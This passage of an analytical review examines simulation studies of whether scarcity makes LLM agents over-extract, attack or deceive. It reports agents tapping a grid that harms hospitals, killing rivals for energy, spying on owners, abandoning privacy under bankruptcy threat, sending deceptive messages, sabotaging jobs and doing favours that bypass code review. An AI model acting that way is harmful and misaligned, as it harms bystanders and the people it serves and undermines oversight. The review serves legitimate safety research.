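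| Ratio 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ratio 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.355 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth and higher demand | 0.716 | 0.193 | 0.717 |

The match between Grok and the fixed policy is hard to attribute to chance, because it holds in all five conditions and Grok's ten runs at 1.1 differed by only about 0.001. At the higher reasoning effort, the match is even closer, with a gap of 0.581 for Grok and 0.582 for the fixed policy.

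### Grok, GPT and Gemini compared with the fixed request

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report the agents' total requests only for the ratio of 1.2, averaged over the first 12 rounds. The totals were 1.04 times peak regrowth for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini. For comparison, households that always requested their full shortfall would average 10.17 kilowatt-hours over those rounds. That is 1.11 times peak regrowth, rather than 1.2, because the batteries covered most of the first night.

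For the first half of the run, Grok households seem to have requested their full shortfall without cutting back, whatever the state of the reserve. For this model, the damage from slower regrowth is a mechanical effect.

Scarcity did eventually make Grok use less. If the households had carried on in the same way after the reserve ran out, they would have bought about 112 kilowatt-hours from the grid at a ratio of 1.2, but they bought 28. The only other way to deal with the shortfall was to switch off flexible demand, so they must have switched off a good deal of it. By then the reserve was empty and could not regrow, and each household was short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night. Going without half a kilowatt-hour from the start would have prevented the shortfall.

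In the first 12 rounds, GPT asked for about 6 percent less than the full shortfall. This was roughly a third of the cut needed, but it delayed the reserve's exhaustion to around round 20, compared with round 14 under the fixed policy. GPT's gap was also well below the fixed policy's at 1.1, and somewhat below it with fast regrowth. If scarcity affected GPT's behaviour at all, it made GPT more restrained.

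It is less clear whether GPT held back because of the shortage or always did. There are no request figures for the other ratios, but wear on the reserve indirectly measures how much energy passed through it. At a ratio of 1.0, where supply just meets demand, the reserve lost 1.5 kilowatt-hours of capacity under GPT, compared with 1.54 under the fixed policy. GPT was therefore requesting close to its full shortfall. The published figure of 1.5 is rounded, so GPT may already have been holding back slightly.

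Gemini looks like the exception. Its households requested 13.6 kilowatt-hours a round, which is 1.48 times peak regrowth and a third more than the full shortfall. A defender of the scarcity view could cite this as evidence that agents take extra when supplies are short.

But households in the simulation can't request more than they need after using their batteries, so the total can exceed 11 kilowatt-hours only if they put less of their surplus into the batteries. They must have been putting it into the reserve instead, because twelve rounds of requests at that rate come to 163 kilowatt-hours, while the opening stock and the fastest possible regrowth supply at most 140. Yet the average Gemini run didn't empty the reserve until round 17, three rounds later than under the fixed policy.

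The Gemini households put energy in by day and took it back at night. The high request figure counts only what they took out, not what they had put in.

The Gemini households did this without scarcity too. At a ratio of 1.0, their reserve lost 2.7 kilowatt-hours of capacity, which implies that contributions and withdrawals together came to about 18 kilowatt-hours a round. If the households were covering their full demand, they were contributing about 3.6 kilowatt-hours a round and requesting about 14.6. Their early requests at a ratio of 1.2 were no higher. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that the shortage made Gemini request more. Gemini's gaps at 1.1 and 1.2 are also smaller than the fixed policy's, so the households were taking less on balance than agents that ignored the reserve.

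The figures do not show that scarcity increased what agents took for any of the three models. Scarcity still led to over-extraction, because requests that are harmless at one regrowth rate can be ruinous at a lower one. The agents did not cut back enough while a small cut would still have worked. For someone running a shared battery, this failure may matter as much as greed would, but the remedy is different. Agents that turn greedy under pressure need restraining when supplies run low, whereas agents that carry on as usual may only need to be told, early and clearly, what a safe request is.

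The first round offers a cleaner test for a behavioural effect, because households in the four main conditions see the same information except for the expected inflow. Any difference between conditions in first-round contributions and requests must therefore come from the inflow figure. In later rounds the reserves also differ, so a household in the 1.2 condition may face a low reserve while one in the 0.8 condition faces a full one.

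### Impatience or habit

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret their results as a problem of time horizons. GPT's gaps correspond to an open-access benchmark with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's to one between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's to one near 0.90. They describe the groups as behaving like "impatient optimisers", protecting today's supply at the expense of tomorrow's. They don't blame greed for the depletion, and self-interest alone can't explain it, since selfish but patient households would have preserved the reserve.

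They also caution that they haven't measured how patient any model is. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

The fixed request is another possible explanation, and a simpler one. At 1.1 and 1.2, it produces the same gaps as the benchmark with a discount factor of 0.90, so we can't distinguish the two explanations there. Their predictions differ in the condition with fast regrowth and higher demand. Households with a discount factor of 0.90 would largely preserve that reserve, with a gap of 0.193, while the fixed policy gives a gap of 0.716. Grok's gap was 0.717. GPT and Gemini, at 0.630, were also far worse than the impatient benchmark. A lower discount factor in this condition could still explain the results as impatience, but the same model would then need a different degree of impatience each time the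 researchers changed the reserve, whereas a habit of requesting whatever is missing needs no such adjustment.

That habit is also close to a literal reading of the prompt, in which each household's goals are to meet its demand and to limit both grid purchases and switching off. The researchers tested only this prompt, so they can't say how much of the result depends on it.

The study's other stated limits are mostly about scope. It used three model families, and every group consisted of copies of one model that could not talk or make rules. The benchmarks assume an endless game and households that never adjust their fractions as the reserve falls, whereas the agents played 24 rounds and could change course in any round. The open-access solution is approximate and might change with a different weighting of grid purchases against switching off. None of these limits affects the finding that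 the reserve ran down when it could have been saved, but they matter more for the claim that the agents resemble optimisers with a particular level of patience.

### Evidence from other simulations

Gupta and colleagues also compared a harsh lake, with a regrowth rate of 0.2, to a rich one, with a rate of 0.6. In the harsh lake, groups of smaller models over-fished early and collapsed soon afterwards, whether they started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. The researchers attribute this to a failure to adapt.

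The design of Gupta and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that scarcity itself causes over-extraction. The prompts state how much fish villagers need to survive but not how fast the fish regrow, so villagers can't know at the start which lake they are fishing in, and their opening effort can't be a reaction to slow regrowth. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast between the lakes. Gupta and colleagues express the catch as a multiple of the largest sustainable one, which, with a capacity of 300, is 45 fish a round in the rich lake and only 15 in the harsh one. The same catch therefore looks like three times as much fishing pressure in the harsh lake. A test for a behavioural effect would need the raw effort in each lake, which they don't tabulate.

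Shrinking the resource has effects that are just as large and just as hard to interpret. In the runs without law-making, the share of Rehm's groups that survived intact fell from 52.5 percent with the full lake to 5 percent and then to zero as the lake's capacity dropped.

Downes and colleagues put agents' survival at stake without making the resource scarcer. They tested 540 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. In a task modelled on GovSim, groups of four agents drew on a shared buffer for eight periods. For a third of the agents, withdrawals went into a private reserve that started at 50 units and lost 20 each period, and an agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently eliminated. To last all eight periods, these agents had to withdraw an average of at least 13.75 units per period.

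Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents playing for survival, depending on the model, went insolvent because they took too little, which counts against the view that the need to survive makes agents over-extract. The Claude agents in this group averaged 13.4 units, just under what they needed. Nova agents raised their withdrawals over time, but too late for many of them. In the last period, Claude agents with nothing at stake took 17.7 units more than in the middle of the game, while those playing for survival took only 6 more.

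Afterwards, Downes and colleagues asked all 540 agents how much they would take for each possible level of the others' withdrawals. None gave a plan of maximum extraction. When the others took little, Llama agents playing for survival said they would take about 18 units, while those with nothing at stake said they would take 30 or more.

This is limited evidence against the idea that pressure to survive automatically turns language model agents into exploiters. The agents read a description of a shared resource, but there was no actual commons, because the program granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals could affect another's survival. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and think the agents were following the cooperative script that the description suggested. Agents might act differently if they could see their neighbours' withdrawals reducing their own supply.

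The most direct sign that scarcity changes behaviour concerns deception. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between trading agents and found that the odds of a misaligned message were 58 percent higher when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. But when other language models judged the messages, the increase was only 31 to 36 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The study also didn't assign low stock at random, so whatever left agents short may also have affected their messages. And a false message from an agent that is running out of stock may be a lie to get supplies, or a mistake the agent made because it was busy and didn't check its facts.

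## The view that the model and its instructions matter more than scarcity

A rival explanation is that a model's training and instructions largely determine how readily it takes too much, attacks others or harms outsiders, and that scarcity at most amplifies this tendency. If so, agents that behave badly in a shortage should already do so to some extent when resources are plentiful.

Testing this view means putting many models through the same situation at several resource levels. The closest test is a simulation by Mohammadi and Yavari, in which agents can share a battery or tap a power grid that serves hospitals and homes. It covers eleven models at three resource levels, with ten runs of each combination.

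### Eleven models, one power grid

Each run uses four copies of the same model, and each agent needs 12.5 units of power to last all 13 turns. In the scarcest setting, each agent starts with 10 units and the shared battery holds another 10. Both figures are 15 in the middle setting and 30 in the richest, so in those two settings an agent can survive on its starting power alone.

Agents must be in one room to draw from the battery, another to tap the grid and a third to give each other power, and moving between rooms takes a whole turn. They can also talk, invite others to a meeting or wait. The prompt gives survival as the agent's primary goal at every resource level. It describes tapping the grid as a major ethical violation that directly harms humans, but also lists it under the heading "Allowed Actions".

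The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents tapped the grid. The maximum possible is 52, if every agent taps on every turn.

| Model | Taps, 30 units each | Taps, 15 units each | Taps, 10 units each | Agents surviving, 10 units each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100 |
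| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40 |

The average number of taps varies far more between models than between levels of resources. When power is plentiful, the averages range from 0 to 26.6 taps. The largest increase that scarcity caused was 11.6 taps, in Qwen 2.5 72B. Differences between models account for about 96 percent of the variation among the 33 averages in the table. The level of resources accounts for about 1 percent, and the remaining 3 percent comes from models responding differently to scarcity.

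Mohammadi and Yavari found a statistically significant change between plenty and scarcity in five of the eleven models. One of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, rose only from no taps to about one per run. The other four (o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek) were also the four that tapped most when power was plentiful, as the amplification view predicts.

The models that left the grid alone had agents shut down as a result. In the scarcest setting, more than half of the Claude agents shut down, although the battery could have kept all of them going. The Claude agents drained the battery in practically every run, so they must have divided it unevenly.

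### Taps that nobody needed

In the scarcest setting, each agent is 2.5 units short and each tap yields 10. Even a group that never used the battery would need only four taps, one per agent. The Qwen 2.5 72B agents averaged 31 taps, nearly eight each. In the two richer settings, they needed none. The need to survive therefore can't explain most of what these agents took.

The threat to survival also cannot explain when the taps increased. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average rose by 9.6 between the richest setting and the middle one, where every agent could still survive without help, but by only 1.7 between the middle setting and the scarcest, where survival was uncertain. DeepSeek tapped less in the scarcest setting than in the middle one.

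Published logs for Qwen 2.5 72B suggest a simpler reason, which is that the battery ran out sooner when power was scarce. With plenty of power, the agents took small, even amounts from the battery until it was empty, and all four moved to the grid in turn 7. In the scarcest setting they did the same but moved in turn 4. If the agents tapped on every turn from the move onward, they would tap 24 times with plenty of power and 36 times in the scarcest setting. This difference of 12 is close to the measured difference of 11.6.

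These logs come from single runs that Mohammadi and Yavari chose as illustrations, so they may not be typical. But if most runs went this way, the rise of nearly 60 percent in Qwen's violations is largely mechanical. The agents followed one rule throughout, using the battery first and then the grid, so a smaller battery left more turns for the grid.

DeepSeek's logs look more like a change in behaviour. With plenty of power, three of the four agents tried to negotiate when the battery ran out. In the scarcest setting, one agent was already waiting at the grid before the battery was empty, and the others soon gave up on talking. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents turned to the grid with almost no shortage. In one run in the richest setting, an agent that had 29 units set off for the grid on the first turn to "secure a power advantage early in the game".

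### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami also found large differences between models facing the same shortage. In their two-agent test, with no new energy to find, either agent can kill the other for its energy or give away some of its own. The prompt describes the rules and available actions but sets no goal.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

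Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the results also fits six trials per model. Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what one trial with two acts of sharing and five trials with none would give. On that count, GPT-4o's 83.3 percent is five attacks in six trials.

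With so few trials, only the largest differences between models are strong evidence. If GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally likely to attack, a split as uneven as five attacks to none would occur about 1.5 percent of the time. A split of three to none would occur about 18 percent of the time, so the evidence that the Gemini models are more violent than the models that never attacked is weak. A model that attacks in none of six trials could still have a true attack rate of more than a third.

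The test has no version in which the two agents have plenty of food, so it can't show whether hunger caused the attacks. In a longer simulation from the same study, food grew back, the population could reach 60, and agents were free to share, attack and reproduce. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked there too, while GPT-4.1-mini didn't. This suggests that some models attack even without a famine, although the simulation doesn't show how much more often they attack during a famine.

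Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models pick up from human writing, and they suggest that larger models are more aggressive. The results don't fit the claim about size well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. A single survival instinct also doesn't fit the results of another test, in which agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half the trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave its energy away, walked into it in only a third of trials. Each model seems to have particular habits for particular situations rather than a general wish to stay alive.

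### Robots that starved with food in hand

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put a robot in an isolated town with its owner and one other person. The robot ran on the model being tested, and GPT-4o played the two humans. Each of the three had 15 units of food, no more was coming, and staying healthy took three units a day. The prompt told the robot that avoiding death was its top priority and that it was able to rob or steal. Another language model searched the logs for ethical violations.

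Over three runs, robots using DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 violations each, compared with 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.33 for o4-mini and none for GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of DeepSeek-R1's violations were spying, which included watching the robot's owner for chances to get extra food from him. None of the robots stole or killed.

These results fit the view that the model matters most, but the experiment is a poor test of scarcity. It had no version with abundant food, and the robots starved because they failed to eat, before food ran short. They died within about three and a half days on average, with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten.

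### What a few sentences can change

Masumori and Ikegami repeated their starvation test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent. One might expect the opposite, since killing in a game harms nobody. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a real survival instinct, which the sentence switched off by removing the threat. The sentence may also have led the model to continue a different kind of story, one in which players cooperate. The result bears on whether behaviour in simulations predicts behaviour outside them.

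The number of attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. A gap that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the sentence had no effect, so the result is suggestive at best. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none according to the results table, but the accompanying text describes the opposite.

Mohammadi and Yavari have stronger evidence. They tried to give agents something like a conscience. Each agent has two hidden counters, one for guilt and one for satisfaction. Tapping the grid adds 10 to the guilt counter, which then falls by one each turn. Giving or receiving power adds 8 to the satisfaction counter, and sitting at the discussion table adds 5. When a counter is high enough, the program inserts a sentence into what the agent reads on its next turn. If the guilt counter is high enough,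 the agent reads that it feels "a strong sense of guilt" and wants to correct its mistake.

The researchers tried this on two of the models with the most violations, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. For comparison, they tested a version without counters, in which the opening prompt only told agents that tapping the grid makes them feel guilty and sharing power makes them feel satisfied. In a third version, agents with counters also kept a written memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. The table shows the average number of taps per run.

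| Model and starting power | No addition | Instructions only | Signals | Signals and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 units | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15 units | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10 units | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 30 units | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 15 units | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 10 units | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

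Mohammadi and Yavari report that the signals reduced violations by up to 54 percent, but this figure is in percentage points and understates the relative reduction. In the scarcest setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from tapping on 69 percent of its turns to about 15 percent, and the number of taps fell by 77 percent, from 36.0 to 8.2.

The guilt signal accounted for nearly all of the reduction in Gemini 2.0 Flash's tapping. In the scarcest setting, the model tapped 8.8 times with only the guilt signal and 33.1 times with only the satisfaction signal, hardly less than with no signals. Qwen 2.5 72B responded to the satisfaction signal as well. With plenty of power, satisfaction alone cut its taps from 19.7 to 4.3, and guilt alone cut them to 3.9. In the scarcest setting, it tapped 20.3 times with satisfaction alone and 8.9 times with guilt alone.

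The researchers conclude that the signals are far more effective than moral instructions alone, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen 2.5 72B in the scarcest setting, where there were 6.9 taps with the signals and 20.8 with the instructions. The results are close in the other five rows, and the instructions did slightly better when power was plentiful. The signals and memory together did better than the instructions in five of the six rows.

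Mohammadi and Yavari think the instructions failed with Qwen because agents that know in advance they will feel guilty can plan around it. In the logs, agents with the instructions planned to tap the grid now and make up for it later by giving power away. With the signals, guilt comes only after the act, which has the drawback that it can't prevent a first offence. The four Qwen agents with signals and memory made 3.9 taps between them, almost exactly one each.

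The signals are a kind of instruction, because the program doesn't alter the model but only sends the agent a sentence telling it how it feels and what it wants to do about it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, such a sentence, whether in the opening prompt or after the act, reduced the number of taps in the scarcest setting by about 28, while the move from plenty to scarcity had added only 11.

Chen and colleagues also found that a prompt could outweigh a severe shortage. They gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other person 100, then asked the robot for a plan for its first day. Over ten plans, DeepSeek-R1 produced 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, and o4-mini produced two thefts. When the researchers added a prompt encouraging ethical behaviour, neither model planned any violations. However, each plan covered only one day, and the test didn't include the hunger that would have followed.

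### Moral settings and the threat of bankruptcy

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) builds on GovSim but puts survival at stake in business games with no shared stock. Nine models each played a repeated public goods game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that either always cooperated or always defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

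The games came in a neutral version and in three versions where cooperating was also the ethical choice. In those three, cooperating meant honouring a contract to report earnings truthfully, protecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product without harming the environment. In half of the runs, the prompt added that an agent earning less than 20 in any month would go bankrupt. The prompts gave the agents no goal. Each model played every combination five times.

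The risk of bankruptcy reduced cooperation in eight of the nine models, averaged over all combinations of game, setting and opponent. The drop was as small as 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated very slightly more.

The ethical setting made a bigger difference than the threat of bankruptcy for all nine models. GPT-4o cooperated 20 percent of the time in the neutral games and 68 percent in the ethical ones, while the threat of bankruptcy lowered its overall rate by only 11 percentage points. The choice of model mattered even more. In the ethical settings, average cooperation ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3 to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

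The settings changed what defecting meant, from a move in a game to breaking a contract or misusing private messages, but included no instructions to behave well. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning had little effect. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by about 2 points on average.

### An effect in some models is still an effect

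One reply is that people use a particular model rather than an average of eleven, so it matters little to someone using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the risk of bankruptcy hardly affects Llama. In the prisoner's dilemma about users' privacy, with an opponent that always cooperated, Claude protected privacy in every round when it faced no risk of bankruptcy, but in only 1.7 percent of rounds when it did. Claude didn't need to violate privacy to stay in business. In a month with 88 new users, mutual restraint earned each company 44, more than twice the threshold.

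This case is a problem for the idea that scarcity only amplifies what is already there, because without the threat there was nothing to amplify. The instructions about guilt are another example. Qwen 2.5 72B agents given these instructions tapped only 1.8 times per run when power was plentiful, and anyone testing them only in that setting would have thought the problem nearly solved. In the scarcest setting, they tapped 20.8 times. Scarcity added 19 taps for the instructed agents and fewer than 12 for the uninstructed ones, so the instructions here made the model's behaviour more sensitive to scarcity.

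Defenders of the view could answer that Claude and Qwen had a hidden disposition to behave this way under pressure. That may be true, but if a model's disposition includes however it happens to respond to scarcity, no experiment could count against the view. To be testable, the view must claim that a model's behaviour when resources are plentiful predicts its behaviour when they are scarce. That prediction holds quite well across Mohammadi and Yavari's eleven models, but it can fail badly for a particular model with a particular prompt.

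Which of the two effects looks larger also depends on what a study measures. In the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the regrowth rate mattered more than the choice of model. But the researchers measured the state of the reserve, and a reserve can fall even if the households don't change what they do. Mohammadi and Yavari counted the agents' own acts. Measuring outcomes rather than acts will tend to make the effect of scarcity look larger relative to the differences between models.

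The 96 percent figure has a similar weakness. It depends on which eleven models Mohammadi and Yavari chose, and these ranged from hardly exploitative to relentlessly so. If all eleven had been as alike as o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarcity would have accounted for much more of the variation. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

In a study of a newer model, agents with fewer turns were less likely to help each other, but an instruction to help counteracted this. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, had pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents work on separate programming tasks, where one agent sometimes needed a change to a file that the other controlled. Without being told to help, the second agent did so in 86 percent of tasks when it had 15 turns to finish its own work, in 43 percent when it had 8 and in none when it had 4. When told to help if possible,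 it helped in 87 percent of tasks even with only 4 turns.

Helping less isn't worse conduct here, because the favours bypassed a review the changes were supposed to go through. Choudhury and colleagues also varied the number of turns for only one of their four models, with 20 runs per condition. But scarcity did have a behavioural effect, since the agents with 4 turns were clearly able to help and stopped doing so. A single instruction was enough to cancel that effect.

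## The view that moderate scarcity can increase cooperation

Some researchers think agents cooperate most when resources are moderately scarce. An agent with plenty has little need for others, while one in a severe shortage has nothing to offer them or dies before it can help. Cooperation would therefore rise and then fall as scarcity increases, forming an inverted U. The rise is at least plausible, since people are sometimes more helpful in poor surroundings. If the whole curve is real, an experiment that compares only plenty with severe shortage could miss it.

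### Trading in the Survival Arena

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find such a curve. The title refers to a psychological law, based on a 1908 study of mice, that performance is best under a medium amount of stress. Pasichnyk placed 16 agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a nine-by-nine grid called the Survival Arena. Eight sources each produce three units of food per turn, and five others produce tokens used as money. Each turn, an agent can gather, move, rest, train, propose a trade or attack an agent on the same square. The prompt lists the actions but gives no advice on how to behave.

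Each agent consumes a fixed amount of food per turn, called the upkeep, and dies when its food runs out. Pasichnyk varied the upkeep from 2 to 7 without changing the food supply, and measured cooperation by the number of completed trades in a game of up to 60 turns. One game was planned for each level, but a configuration error caused the upkeep 3 game to run at upkeep 2, so upkeep 2 had two games and upkeep 3 had none. The demand-to-yield ratio in the table is the food that all 16 agents need per turn divided by the 24 units that grow back.

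| Upkeep | Demand-to-yield ratio | Completed trades | Actions spent on trade (%) | Actions spent on attacks (%) | Turns | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first game) | 1.3 | 11 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second game) | 1.3 | 12 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 12 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 29 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 16 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 20 | 1 |

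Pasichnyk explains the peak at upkeep 5 as the "edge of viability". At low upkeep, agents settle into a routine of gathering and moving. At 5, they need what others have and live long enough to trade for it, while at 7 they die too soon.

Trade fell after the peak largely because extreme pressure cut the game short, and agents don't seem to have become less willing to trade. At upkeep 7, they spent a larger share of their actions on trade than at any other level, though fewer than half of their offers went through. They completed 0.40 trades per turn, not far below the 0.48 at upkeep 5 and twice the rate at upkeep 2.

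The rise before the peak looks more like a behavioural effect, since the share of actions spent on trade doubled between upkeep 4 and 5. But the share spent on attacks also peaked at upkeep 5, where there were 61 attacks and 29 trades. If moderate pressure changed anything, it made agents interact more, through both attacks and trade.

### One game per level

The peak may be due to chance. Pasichnyk takes the similar results of the two games at upkeep 2 as a sign that games don't vary much, but both games used the same random seed. Three earlier games with the same upkeep and the same number of food and token sources, run on a previous version of the simulation, ended with 37, 4 and 0 trades. One of these results exceeded the supposed peak, and together they span a wider range than the whole curve, which runs from 8 to 29. The change of version may explain part of the difference.

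Trade also had a small peak in an earlier set of games, which covered upkeeps from 0 to 15. There were no trades at upkeep 0, six at upkeep 4 and at most two at each upkeep from 6 onwards. In those games, however, Pasichnyk also removed food and token sources as the upkeep rose.

The main series has no abundant level to compare with. Even at upkeep 2, the "low-pressure" end of the curve, the agents need a third more food than grows back, a slightly higher ratio than in Rehm's smallest lake. Pasichnyk mentions that starting supplies last about 12 turns at upkeep 5, so each agent begins with roughly 60 units. With regrowth, that would have been enough for all 16 to last 60 turns at upkeep 2 if they had divided the food evenly, but only three or four survived. From upkeep 4 upwards, no division could have saved everyone, and the shortage gets more severe as upkeep rises.

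Using the number of trades to measure cooperation also biases the comparison in favour of scarcity. An agent with all the food it needs has no reason to buy more, so the absence of trades at upkeep 0 is weak evidence about how cooperative the agents were.

### Fighting amid plenty

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin found more aggression when food was abundant. They placed 20 agents, running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents lost one unit of energy per step, regained energy by eating and lived for at most 100 steps, but they could reproduce. They could give energy to their neighbours or steal it from them, and they could leave written notes that others could read and edit. The prompt told them they had no set goal.

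Food was scarce and concentrated in the standard condition but plentiful and evenly spread in the abundant one. Each of the study's eight conditions had five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs and labelled what individuals and groups did, and the researchers adjusted the label counts for the number of agents.

At the group level, aggression, territorial conflict and displays of dominance were most common when food was abundant, with scores of 0.33, 0.23 and 0.37. One agent took 20 units from another and announced that it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". The researchers argue that agents that don't have to worry about survival are free to defend territory, whereas moderate scarcity makes collective strategies more valuable. Agents in the abundant condition also had a larger share of their interactions with outsiders, which the researchers think contributed to the conflict.

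The experiment tested only two levels of food, so it can't show an inverted U. The results would look the same if cooperation kept rising with scarcity, and without a harsher level for comparison, there is no basis for calling the scarcity "moderate".

Agents in the abundant condition could also see their last 20 steps, compared with one step in the standard condition. Memory alone doesn't explain the aggression between groups, because there was less of it in another condition where agents had the same long memory but scarce food. But the amount of food and its distribution always changed together, so we can't tell which mattered.

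The results for individual agents fit this view less well. The aggression score was 0.093 with abundant food but 0.12 in a condition where food was scarce and agents couldn't read each other's notes. Agents in that condition also stole energy far more often than in any other. Agents gave energy away most often in the two conditions with long memory, one with scarce food and one with abundant food, so generosity seems to have depended more on memory than on food.

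### Paying to think

Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up the resource. Five agents, running on small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, pay energy for every token they generate. The cost is

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. An answer of 5,000 tokens costs a 4-billion-parameter model 150 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 225.

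Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward. Each day for 30 days, the agents recommend actions to each other, then each attempts one job, donates energy or does nothing. An agent with no energy shuts down and can return only if another agent donates to it. Agents are prompted to maximise their own energy in half of the runs and the group's total energy in the other half.

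Under the selfish goal, agents in the standard setting never donated. Under the group goal, they donated about 13 times per run, mostly to revive the two largest models. These rescues put donors at risk. Gemma4-E4B, the most frequent donor, never shut down under the selfish goal but shut down in two of the five runs under the group goal.

Hansen and colleagues then cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day, with mixed results. Under the selfish goal, the three smallest models still lasted all 30 days. Qwen3-8B's average survival fell from 14.0 days to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Under the group goal, both of these larger models shut down sooner, but two of the small ones went from losing energy overall to gaining it. The researchers tentatively suggest that choosing from a shorter list of jobs takes less thought. Agents did spend less energy on deciding, but this explanation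 concerns efficiency and has little to do with cooperation.

Six jobs are also still enough for five agents that can each attempt only one per day. Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to six didn't make the agents more generous. The published rates work out to about 13 donations per run under the group goal and none under the selfish goal, the same as with 12 jobs.

Donations depended on whether any agent needed reviving. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent shut down and none donated, even under the group goal. As with trades in the Survival Arena, a researcher who measured cooperation by donations would find none when resources were plentiful, even if the agents were willing to help.

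How often agents choose the same job is a better measure, because avoiding such collisions is useful at any level of supply. Without the extra charge, when energy was plentiful, there were 19 to 20 collisions per run. The standard setting had 12.8 under the selfish goal and 8.6 under the group goal, and these figures rose to 17.2 and 10.0 with six jobs. Coordination therefore seems to have been best at the intermediate level of scarcity. But the higher counts at the two extremes could have arisen without worse coordination, since more agents were competing for jobs when none had shut down, and two agents are more likely to pick the same job by chance when there are only six.

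In a separate variant, an agent could use its action for the day and pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times across all the runs, each time under the selfish goal. These runs had the usual 12 jobs, so they don't show whether a shortage would make sabotage more common.

### Robbers who accept a ruler

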